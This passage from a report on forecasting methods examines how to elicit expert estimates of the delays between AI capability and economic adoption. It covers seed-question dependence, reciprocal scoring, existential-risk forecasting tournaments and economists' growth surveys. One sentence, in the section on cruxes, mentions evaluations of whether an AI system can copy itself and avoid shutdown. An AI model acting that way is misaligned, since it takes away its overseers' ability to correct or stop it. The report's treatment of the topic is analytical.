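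Calleo measured the size of this problem by simulating experts whose probabilities were correct. The simulated seed questions were placed on a map, and the answers to nearby questions tended to be surprising in the same direction. Only about 5% of these experts should have scored below 0.05. The table shows how many did when the questions were independent and when the dependence was strongest. The last column gives the number of independent questions that would carry as much information as the simulated set.

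| Seed questions | Below 0.05 if independent | Below 0.05 if strongly dependent | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 14.3% | 6 |
| 20 | 4.3% | 24.8% | 9 |
| 30 | 5.2% | 39.1% | 10 |
| 50 | 5.9% | 57.1% | 11 |
| 100 | 6.1% | 68.4% | 13 |

The figure of 68% comes from an extreme case, since hardly any study has 100 seed questions. With ten, the error is much smaller but still about three times what it should be. The table also shows that asking more questions about the same shortage doesn't solve the problem. The formula counts 100 pieces of evidence where there are about 13, so adding questions makes it more likely to rate a good expert as bad. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of them provides no more information than about 15 independent questions.

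Dependence between questions affects generalists' scores most. A well-informed grid engineer already knows some of what causes the delays, so the engineer's remaining surprises are less similar from question to question. In a simulated panel with 20 strongly dependent questions, about a quarter of the perfectly calibrated generalists scored below 0.05. A friction panel that includes professional forecasters could therefore give them too little weight even if they are well calibrated.

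Calleo also estimated the dependence between seed questions in three real studies, which covered political violence, terrorism and conflict, and oil markets and economic growth. The seed questions in these studies asked about similar quantities across regions and periods. The studies' 21, 18 and 20 questions carried about as much information as 11, 13 and 11 independent ones, respectively. These estimates depend on assumptions about which questions resemble each other and how far the resemblance extends. For the first study, other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 8 to 15.

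The simplest correction is to put the equivalent number of independent questions into the formula for the test statistic. If A and B's ten questions were equivalent to only five independent ones, B's calibration score would rise from 0.002 to 0.06 and A's from 0.83 to 0.93. With twice A's information score, B would get 11% of the weight instead of 0.4%, because the same answers would be weaker evidence that he is poorly calibrated.

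Calleo found that, across 45 published studies, halving the number of questions in this way would move more than 5% of the optimised weight in 44% of studies but change the top expert in only 9%. In the simulations, the correction didn't improve the combined forecasts and sometimes made them slightly worse. The uncorrected scores were too low for everyone, but still lowest for the experts who really were poorly calibrated. The correction is mainly useful for deciding whether a low score means that an expert is bad at judging uncertainty.

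If all ten delays are longer than the experts expected, a single shortage may have lengthened them all, or the experts may habitually underestimate delays. The seed answers look the same in both cases, so Calleo recommends using outside records, such as the history of the same quantities. For grid connections, an analyst could check how closely waits in different regions have moved together over the past twenty years.

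Shared causes also weaken some of the evidence for performance weights. If an analyst randomly divides questions about one power shortage into two groups, an expert who happened to expect the shortage will do well on both. The weights will then seem to predict performance on new questions, even though the expert was right about only one event. Calleo suggests keeping related questions in the same group. Colson and Cooke didn't do this, so their results may overstate how well performance weights work in studies whose seed questions had a common cause.

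The problem is easier to avoid when choosing the questions. Of ten buildout questions, perhaps three could concern the current power shortage, while the others could cover car plants, earlier decades and countries with spare electricity. The analyst should record each question's region, period and type of equipment so they can estimate the dependence later. Software for the classical model already lets users reduce the number of questions that count. Anyone who does so should publish their reason for the chosen number, because they could easily pick one that favours a preferred expert.

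### From past delays to an unprecedented one

Even perfectly independent seed questions can't test experts on an economy that AI has already changed. The tests by Colson and Cooke and by Eggstaff and colleagues show that skill on some seed questions carries over to others in the same study, but they can't show that it carries over to a world that works differently.

Barons and Aspinall faced this difficulty in forecasting post-Brexit food prices. They weighted their ten experts using questions about past price changes, although they believed that Brexit had no parallel in modern history. Later prices can't show whether the weighting worked, because Britain didn't leave when the experts had assumed it would.

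Overconfidence is more likely than specialised knowledge to carry over to questions about a takeoff. Knowing how long a grid operator takes to study an application may not help if AI can do the study in an afternoon. The bin counts help show which kind of error an expert makes. B's misses fall equally on both sides, which suggests that his ranges are too narrow. If another expert had five true answers above her 95% quantile and none below her 5% quantile, she would seem to underestimate delays. It is harder to know whether she would make the same mistake about a takeoff.

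Seed questions may also favour the wrong kind of expert. Someone who assumes that everything will take as long as it did last time may do very well on questions about ordinary years. If AI changes how organisations work, the same assumption could make her the least accurate member of the panel. But experts who expect AI to change everything should still be able to answer questions about 2022 well.

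An analyst can reduce this risk by including seed questions about sudden changes, such as a wartime surge in production or a law that removed a long-standing requirement.

The analyst could then calculate the weights from the ordinary periods and test them on the disrupted ones. If the experts who did best in ordinary periods also did best during disruptions, the analyst would have some reason to trust the weights for a takeoff. If the ranking changed completely, equal weights would be the better choice. With only a few disruptions to test, the result will often be unclear, so the study should publish the target estimates under both sets of weights. If the 95% quantile were 12 years with performance weights and 30 with equal weights, for example, readers could see how much the estimate depends on assuming that skill in ordinary periods carries over to a takeoff.

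## Running a forecasting tournament

A forecasting tournament tests experts repeatedly over months or years, rather than once as seed questions do, and usually pays them for accuracy. This is easy to arrange for a question like how long the wait for a grid connection will be next year. The remote-work question is harder because the answer may not be known until the 2040s, and few people will work hard now for a prize they might collect in fifteen years.

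### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament faced an extreme form of this problem. From June to October 2022, 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters estimated the chances of disasters caused by AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The tournament had 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-range questions was linked to particular long-range forecasts.

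The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, lists time horizons of less than three years, ten years, and thirty years or more. Participants first made forecasts alone, then refined them and their written reasons in teams over four stages. The teams eventually brought specialists and superforecasters together.

A prize for correctly predicting extinction wouldn't motivate forecasters, because no one would be left to collect it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that most of the money therefore rewarded participants for persuading others with good arguments, predicting intermediate events such as a small pandemic, or guessing what other people would guess, a method called reciprocal scoring.

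### How reciprocal scoring can reward accuracy

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for predicting another skilled group's median answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed it for questions that nobody can check in time. For the remote-work question, it would work like this:

1. The organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into two teams that have no contact with each other.
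2. The members of each team research the question, discuss it among themselves and submit individual estimates.
3. The organisers pay each person according to how close her estimate is to the other team's median.

If the other team's median is 9 years, a forecaster who answered 8 earns more than one who answered 15, and both learn their results within days.

A forecaster cannot see the other team's answers, but she knows that its members are skilled and are studying the same question. Her best guess at their median is therefore whatever she thinks careful research will show. Karger and colleagues describe this with a model in which a forecaster wants to be close to the truth, close to the others, and spared unnecessary work:

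loss = a × (forecast − truth)² + b × (forecast − others' average)² + cost of effort

Here a is how much she cares about being right, and b is how much the prize matters to her. The forecast that minimises her expected loss is a weighted average:

best forecast = (a × her estimate of the truth + b × her estimate of the others' average) ÷ (a + b)

In the model, each forecaster receives an independent and unbiased piece of evidence, so she expects the others' average to match her own estimate. She therefore does best by reporting what she believes. A larger prize should make the whole group more accurate, because it encourages forecasters to work harder and harder work gives them better evidence.

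The formula also implies that a forecaster who expects the others to disagree with her will shift her report toward theirs. Suppose a permit officer privately expects a delay of 12 years but thinks the other team will say 8. If the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth, she will report 9.

### When both teams share a bias

Reciprocal scoring can't detect a bias that both teams share, and it discourages members from correcting it. Suppose the true delay will be 12 years, but both teams have read the same optimistic reports and settled on 7. Nearly everyone earns the full prize, while a member who suspects the truth and says 12 misses the other team's median by five years and loses money.

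Karger and colleagues tried the method on COVID-19 in August 2020. Two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of the disease in 2020 and 2021, and how eleven policies and two combinations of policies would change those totals. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 (1 would mean identical rankings).

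But the teams' combined median forecast for US pandemic deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the country reported just under 379,000. That was within the forecasters' range, close to their 75% quantile. For 2021 their median was about 110,000, and the country had already reported almost 317,000 by late September. Nobody can check what each policy would have done, so the teams' rankings may still have been right. However, their agreement about policies did not guarantee that they understood how bad the pandemic would get.

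An experiment in June 2021 provides better evidence that reciprocal scoring motivates people. Karger and colleagues randomly divided 1,284 people recruited online into three groups and asked them ten questions about outcomes at the end of the month, such as oil prices and the weather. In the first group, the five people closest to the actual outcomes would each win $100. In the second, the prizes would go to the five people closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The researchers told the third group that the winners would be drawn at random. The first two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third.

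In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) points out that this isn't quite the two-team method. The participants probably assumed that superforecasters would be close to the truth, which gave them more reason to look for the right answer than predicting other amateurs would have. Lehmann reviews more than 25 ways of paying for answers that nobody can verify and concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend using them. In a test of a related scheme, participants quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, while people paid a fixed fee answered more honestly. However, that test made cheating unusually easy because participants played many rounds of a very simple game.

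The 2021 experiment is also weak evidence about ranges, which matter as much as medians for a friction study. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than direct scoring when the researchers added up the squared distances between each quantile and the outcome. But a forecaster can improve her expected result on this measure by moving all her quantiles towards the middle, so it favours people whose ranges are too narrow.

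Reciprocal scoring can also fail if both teams settle on a figure that takes no work to find, such as the first one in the dossier, or if friends on opposite teams agree on their answers in advance. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership secret, using more than two teams and requiring everyone to contribute visibly to the discussion.

Private knowledge is a harder problem, especially for specialists. A forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't will earn more by ignoring it. The researchers' solution is to use large teams whose members share what they find. If each person on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, a team of 50 has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. A friction study is more likely to have teams of 15, which would miss it 21% of the time.

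### Four months without convergence

The tournament offered prizes for persuasion, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion. By the end, the specialists' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the lack of persuasion to people looking for evidence that confirms what they already think when there is little risk of being proved wrong soon. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

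The same participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, which is a reason not to use reciprocal scores as a measure of expertise. An engineer who expects a 30-year delay may wrongly assume that many others do too, and will then score badly even if 30 years is right. Weighting experts by these scores would give more influence to people with conventional opinions.

Avital Morris, who reviewed the tournament with its organisers, notes that the specialists and superforecasters gave similar answers to many short-range questions, although they disagreed strongly about the long-range risks those questions were supposed to predict. The outcomes therefore couldn't show which side was right about the risks. A friction study could easily repeat this mistake. If two engineers both expect five-year grid waits in 2028, but one thinks the remote-work delay will be 4 years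 and the other 25, the actual grid wait won't settle their disagreement.

### The search for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, eleven concerned about AI and eleven sceptical, to look for better questions. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued and searched for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their views and would mostly be known by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

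The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the greater attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI after GPT-4's release.

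One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. The sceptics and the concerned group could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group thought about what had happened to other species when humans arrived.

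Friction may have been part of this disagreement. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Yet the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Some sceptics expected a "long tail" of tasks to keep requiring people. The 405-year gap shows that people who agree about capability can disagree enormously about what follows, but it isn't an estimate of friction, because AI could do most economic work without taking control of the future.

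Near-term economic effects were not strong cruxes for these participants, who were forecasting catastrophe. They could be much better cruxes for friction, since the delay in the running example depends directly on how quickly employers adopt AI. An analyst can estimate how useful a crux is before anyone knows the answer. Suppose two experts consider whether a large US insurer will be settling half of its motor claims automatically by the end of 2028 (the numbers are invented):

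| | Chance of yes | Expected delay if yes | Expected delay if no | Expected delay now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert F | 60% | 5 years | 7.5 years | 6 years |
| Expert G | 20% | 12 years | 22 years | 20 years |

The experts are now 14 years apart. They would be 7 years apart if the question resolved yes and 14.5 if it resolved no. Their probabilities of a yes average 40%, which gives an expected difference of 11.5 years, so this question would close about 18% of the gap on average. The analyst could make the same calculation for every proposed indicator and keep those that would close the most.

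### How accurate the forecasts were

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known. The specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant differences between participant groups. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

The forecasters stopped updating their forecasts at the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and AI then improved much faster than they expected. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four outcomes that occurred. The first three are scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

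| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the specialists.

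These results suggest that forecasters underestimate progress in software and overestimate how quickly a new industry can build equipment. If so, a friction panel would make two errors that partly cancel out. Expecting too little from AI after the starting event would make its delay estimates too long, while underestimating construction times would make those estimates too short.

But the evidence for this pattern is weak. The four AI outcomes all depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to a single surprise than to four separate ones. The superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of only about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen if the outcomes were independent, but a single surprise would have a probability of about 10%. The two climate results may also share causes, such as weak demand and expensive electricity. Experts on solar panels and batteries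 had made the opposite error, expecting costs to fall more slowly than they did.

The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. They may simply have been more optimistic about technology. These two questions therefore don't justify adding a fixed number of years to every buildout estimate. A panel's own seed questions are a better basis for a correction.

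Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and weak evidence suggests it beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula. Many friction indicators, such as wait times for electrical transformers, also change slowly, so the trend formula will be hard to beat there too.

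Accuracy on the resolved short-range questions also did not show whose long-range forecasts to believe, because its correlations with forecasts of long-range risks were all close to zero. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, which will allow a test over eight years instead of two or three.

### Near-term questions for a friction tournament

A tournament on real-world frictions could run from January 2027 to December 2028 with 30 specialists in law, management and engineering and 30 generalist forecasters. The organisers would randomly split each group between two teams so that the teams had similar knowledge.

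Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend clusters of early indicators that are each strongly related to the long-range outcome but only weakly to each other. Six such questions for frictions might be:

| Class | Question | What the answer would help show |
|---|---|---|
| Buildout | How many gigawatts of data-centre capacity will begin operating in the United States in 2027? | Whether construction keeps up with demand |
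| Buildout | Of 20 named data centres still waiting for grid power in January 2027, how many will have it by September 2028? | How long power holds up finished buildings |
| Regulation | In how many states will AI be legally able to renew a routine prescription without a licensed person's approval on 1 July 2028? | Whether professions open to AI |
| Regulation | How many states will pass a law before October 2028 requiring a person to approve every refused insurance claim? | Whether legislatures reserve work for people |
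| Adoption | Of 30 named insurers that settle no motor claims automatically in January 2027, how many will settle a tenth of them that way by September 2028? | How long firms take to use software that already works |
| Adoption | By what percentage will employment in US telephone call centres change between January 2027 and September 2028? | Whether adoption replaces hours of human work |

The insurer question is especially valuable because it measures a small version of the target delay, the time between software being able to do a job and firms using it. A real tournament would need several more such questions about other industries.

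Participants would give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles and could change them at any time. A suitable scoring rule gives each quantile a penalty:

- If the outcome is above the quantile, the penalty is the quantile's probability × the distance between them.
- If the outcome is below the quantile, the penalty is (1 − the quantile's probability) × the distance between them.

Suppose a forecaster's 95% quantile for a wait is 30 months. If the wait turns out to be 40 months, her penalty is 0.95 × 10, or 9.5. If it is 20 months, her penalty is 0.05 × 10, or 0.5. She minimises her expected penalty by stating the quantile she believes, so she has no incentive to widen her range. The organisers could divide each penalty by that of a simple trend forecast to compare penalties on questions measured in gigawatts with those on questions measured in months. This would also show which forecasters beat the trend.

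Payments should rise steadily with accuracy, because if only the top five won anything, someone in twentieth place would have nothing to lose by making a wild guess. Organisers should also be careful about rewarding people for beating the crowd. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that someone who knows nothing about a question can improve a cumulative relative score by submitting the crowd's average. One of the paper's authors, a highly ranked forecaster on Metaculus, thought that a newcomer who copied the site's median on every question could reach the top 100 within months. Requiring everyone to answer the same questions, and hiding the median until they had done so, would remove much of this advantage.

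### Scoring long-range delays reciprocally

For the remote-work question, each participant would give two sets of quantiles, one for her own belief and one for her prediction of the other team's median answers. The organisers would pay for the second set and use the first in the study. The permit officer could then enter both her 12 years and her 8. She would not be paid for her own belief, but working to predict the other team should improve it too.

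If most participants expected a longer delay than they predicted the other team would expect, the analyst would learn that they were underestimating how many others expected a long delay.

The payment should depend on the ratio between a prediction and the other team's median, because absolute differences would give too much weight to the longest delays. Missing a 95% quantile of 40 years by 10 years produces a squared error of 100, while missing a median of 8 years by 2 produces an error of 4, although both predictions are off by a quarter. Comparing the logarithms of the prediction and the other team's median avoids this problem.

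The organisers could give specialists a reason to use private knowledge by letting the teams exchange written evidence, but not estimates, before their final answers. This would make the teams less independent, so the organisers should record everyone's estimates both before and after the exchange.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose "shadowing" questions that resolve slowly with reciprocal ones that organisers can score at once. They regard reciprocal scores as imperfect substitutes for accuracy and would trust them only if they prove useful, for example by predicting real outcomes. A friction tournament could test this by asking participants to predict the other team's medians on the near-term questions as well as the 20-year ones. If the people who did this best on the near-term questions were no better than others at forecasting the actual outcomes, the organisers should not use reciprocal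 scores to decide whose 20-year forecasts to believe. Even if they were better, both teams could share a bias about the distant future. The organisers could look for signs of such a bias by checking whether both teams had underestimated most of the near-term delays.

### When a condition never occurs

Some of the most useful questions depend on events that may not happen. For example, participants might forecast how many insurers will settle claims automatically if Congress passes a law before 2028 making companies liable for their AI systems' mistakes. If the law doesn't pass, the forecasts can't be scored.

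The usual solution is to cancel the question and leave it out of everyone's score. Lehmann notes that proper scoring rules, under which people do best by stating their true beliefs, keep this property even when the organisers might not score an answer. Forecasters therefore still have an incentive to be honest, but less incentive to work hard. If the law has a 10% chance of passing, a $200 prize is worth only $20 in advance, and few people will spend a day researching the question.

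A practical rule would have four parts:

1. Before forecasting begins, the organisers state exactly what counts as the condition, the deadline for it and who decides whether it has occurred.
2. If the condition occurs, they score the last forecast each person made before it did, since later forecasts no longer assume anything.
3. If the deadline passes without it, they cancel the question for everyone and publish the forecasts.
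4. If participants' median probability for the condition is below 20% at the start, the organisers use reciprocal scoring for that question from the beginning.

The 20% threshold is a compromise. A lower threshold would put most of the effort into questions that the organisers would later cancel, and a much higher one would replace too many real tests with guesses about other people's opinions.

The running example is conditional on AI becoming able to do 80% of remote work in 2030. Even if that happens, the delay could last for decades, so reciprocal scoring is the only practical choice.

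At the start, participants should also write down how each near-term outcome would change their estimate of the remote-work delay. For example, expert G's entry would be 12 years if a large insurer automates half its claims and 22 if none does. At the end of 2028, the organisers would ask for new estimates and compare them with these entries. If an insurer had automated half its claims and G still said 20 years, he would have to explain what else had changed his mind.

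## What existing AI panels say about adoption and growth

Two large panels have already forecast how widely people will use AI and how much it will add to economic growth. Their members knew about licensing laws, cautious managers and crowded power grids, so the forecasts presumably allow for frictions. If an analyst could estimate those frictions from the published numbers, a new panel would be less necessary.

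### The economists' survey

The most detailed growth forecasts come from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026:

| Group | Finished the survey | Final sample |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 90 | 69 |
| AI company staff | 30 | 27 |
| AI policy researchers | 27 | 25 |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 38 |
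| General public | 401 | 401 |

The final sample excludes specialists who turned out not to meet their group's criteria. Only 3% of the 4,866 invited economists and AI specialists finished, compared with 70% of the superforecasters and 29% of the public. Answering the questions took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour, so it probably appealed most to people already interested in the subject.

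Karger and colleagues invited every winner of the Nobel Prize in economics, but only two of the 69 economists who took part came from the group of well-known names. Participants were also younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for experience and continent, which changed the results little. Weighting can't correct for any difference in opinion between economists who accepted and those who declined.

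Each participant gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory.

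On average, the economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14%.

The instructions told participants that the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people have adopted it. They also told participants to consider that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integrating AI could delay its use. A task counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. These rules would also suit a friction study, but the instructions listed possible delays without listing possible accelerators, which may have lowered forecasts slightly.

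Participants forecast the economy both overall and within each scenario, so Karger and colleagues could check whether the answers were consistent. Suppose an economist expects growth of 2.5% overall, gives rapid progress a 25% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens. Growth in the other two scenarios must then average about 1.3%. If she also forecast 2% for slow progress and 2.6% for moderate, her answers conflict. The researchers contacted people whose answers conflicted and let them revise. They removed some of the conflicting forecasts that remained and kept others. Together, the revisions and removals changed the group results only slightly.

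### Faster growth, but no explosion

The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US growth, averaged over five years. "AI experts" combines the company staff and policy researchers.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
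| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even the economists' overall forecast is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compare it with. But 3.5% growth in a world where machines surpass people at most tasks is below the US average of about 4.1% from 1951 to 1973.

The economists were far from sure how fast growth would be under rapid AI progress. Their median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for 2045–2049 were 1% and 7%, and the AI experts' were 2.3% and 9.3%. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied too heavily on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

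The forecasts for 2025–2029 contain little information about friction. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, so the most capable systems may not exist until after that period. Only the forecasts for 2045–2049 cover an economy that has had time to respond to those systems.

### The delays economists mentioned

Participants also explained their forecasts in writing. The researchers used language models to identify and count the recurring themes, and checked the list by hand. Economists most often explained why they expected powerful AI to add so little growth by writing that it would spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably.

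The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a shorter account of the survey, adds that some economists expected power plants, data centres and robot factories to take many years to build. Others expected gains to be small wherever human labour remains a bottleneck.

The economists' reasons therefore include adoption, buildout and policy responses. But they also include trade wars, an ageing population and falling immigration, which would slow growth even without AI. Some economists thought that people leaving the workforce, social unrest or war could reduce output in the rapid scenario. An analyst who counted everything that kept the forecasts low as friction would include all of these factors.

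The reasons also don't include durations. The number of economists who mentioned slow adoption shows how many thought it important, but one may have had three years in mind and another thirty.

### Whether experts disagree about AI or about the economy

In 2025, Cunningham argued that people predict different economic futures mainly because they expect different AI, not because they disagree about economics. He counted the speed of adoption among the economic questions that mattered less. If he is right, experts given the same path of AI capability should estimate fairly similar delays.

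Karger and colleagues used their survey to test this. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's quantiles, once for the overall forecast and once for rapid progress. They treated slow and moderate progress as a single scenario and calculated its distribution from the other two. They excluded the economists for whom this calculation gave an impossible result, who made up 11% to 21% of the group, depending on the question.

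They then split the total variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into four parts. The last column covers the share of adults who are working or looking for work.

| Source of variance among economists | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
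| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely each scenario is | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists being very unsure what will happen. Disagreement between them about what a given level of AI would do to the economy accounts for 16.1% of the variance, while disagreement about the chance of reaching that level accounts for only 0.3%.

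However, that 0.3% is small partly because the economists expect AI to have modest effects. Suppose two of them put the probability of rapid progress at 5% and 25%, and both think it would add one percentage point to growth. Their overall forecasts then differ by 0.2 points. If two others expect 2% and 3% growth within the same scenario, they differ by one point, which produces 25 times as much variance. But if everyone thought rapid progress would add six points instead of one, the disagreement about its probability would produce 36 times as much variance as it did.

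Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may not capture the most extreme expectations in the AI industry. Cunningham could therefore be right about a wider group, including those who think sufficiently capable AI would cause explosive growth.

Combining slow and moderate progress also hides some disagreement about AI. The middle half of the economists put the probability of slow progress between 17% and 60%, and their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differed by 0.6 percentage points. A rough calculation suggests that this disagreement accounts for about 1.5% of the total variance in the 2025–2029 forecasts, which is several times the published 0.3% but far below 16.1%.

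The long-range results are harder to interpret because the scenarios end in 2030. Two economists who imagine the same AI in that year may expect very different AI in 2045, and the decomposition counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement within a scenario. Karger and colleagues note that participants may also have pictured different abilities under the same label. They think this mattered little, because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming better software and slower robots.

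The survey is good evidence that economists would disagree even if they all received the same description of AI. It doesn't show how much of that disagreement concerns friction, because "economic effects" also covers new jobs, government policy and how much growth AI would cause once everyone used it.

### Forecasts of adoption and electricity

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), started in June 2025, covers adoption more directly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports its first three surveys of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. The experts answer new questions every month and answer some earlier ones again.

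The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market page that quotes the panel, gives a forecast of 8% for 2027, and that year's result will provide an early check on the panel's forecast. The economists' survey included nearly the same question, and its median answer for 2030 was 10.1%, or 24.2% if progress is rapid.

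It is not clear why the two panels differ so much. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between economists, computer scientists and other experts, so the mix of professions probably doesn't explain it. Background data may have played a part. LEAP's experts saw an estimate that AI assisted with 2% of work hours in 2024, which a later version of the same research put at about 4%. An expert who expected ninefold growth would have given a much higher forecast after seeing the corrected figure. But the economists' survey used a 2024 estimate of 3.35% and still produced lower forecasts than LEAP, so a better starting figure alone wouldn't make the panels agree.

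The forecasts of AI's electricity use also differ:

| Share of US electricity that AI uses | 2030 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 7% | 12% in 2040 |
| Economists, overall | 4% | 8% in 2050 |
| Economists, rapid progress | 7.4% | 15% in 2050 |

Both surveys put current use at about 1%. *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026) reports an Electric Power Research Institute estimate that data centres will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030. This is compatible with LEAP's 7%, because data centres also do a lot of work unrelated to AI. The institute's demand estimates are about 60% higher than it anticipated two years earlier, so the experts were forecasting something that electricity specialists have recently underestimated.

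LEAP's later surveys show how quickly such forecasts can go out of date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours 80% of the time. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Participants in the institute's 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, and LEAP's experts may be doing the same. A low adoption forecast may therefore come from expecting weak AI in 2030 rather than strong frictions.

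People who are more optimistic about AI progress don't necessarily make different economic forecasts. In February 2026, LEAP's experts gave rapid progress a higher probability than participants in the economists' survey had, but Karger and colleagues found little difference between the two groups' economic forecasts. This fits their conclusion that expectations about AI explain little of the disagreement over growth, although the comparison is between different people.

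*Introducing LEAP* explains that the organisers asked experts to list, in their own words, things such as AI's cognitive limitations, then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next survey. A friction panel could likewise ask experts to list possible causes of delay before the analyst decides which ones to ask about.

### Reading a delay from the adoption forecasts

The adoption forecasts seem to offer a quick way to estimate the delay in the running example. Assuming rapid AI progress, the economists expected AI to assist with 24.2% of work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. A straight line between these points reaches 50% around 2044, which looks like a delay of about 14 years from 2030.

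But an hour of work counts as AI-assisted even if AI only corrects the spelling, while the running example requires AI to do nearly the whole task. By that stricter standard, AI would reach half of all work later than 2044. The statistic can also understate automation, because fully automated work drops out of it. An insurer's claims department that runs without people has no work hours left for AI to assist with. The superforecasters expected only 33% of hours to be AI-assisted in 2050 even with rapid progress, but this could reflect either slow adoption or a great deal of automation. The figures also cover all work, not just remote work.

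A low AI share of electricity use is also hard to interpret, because it could result from more efficient chips or from a shortage of grid connections or customers.

### Reading a delay from the growth forecasts

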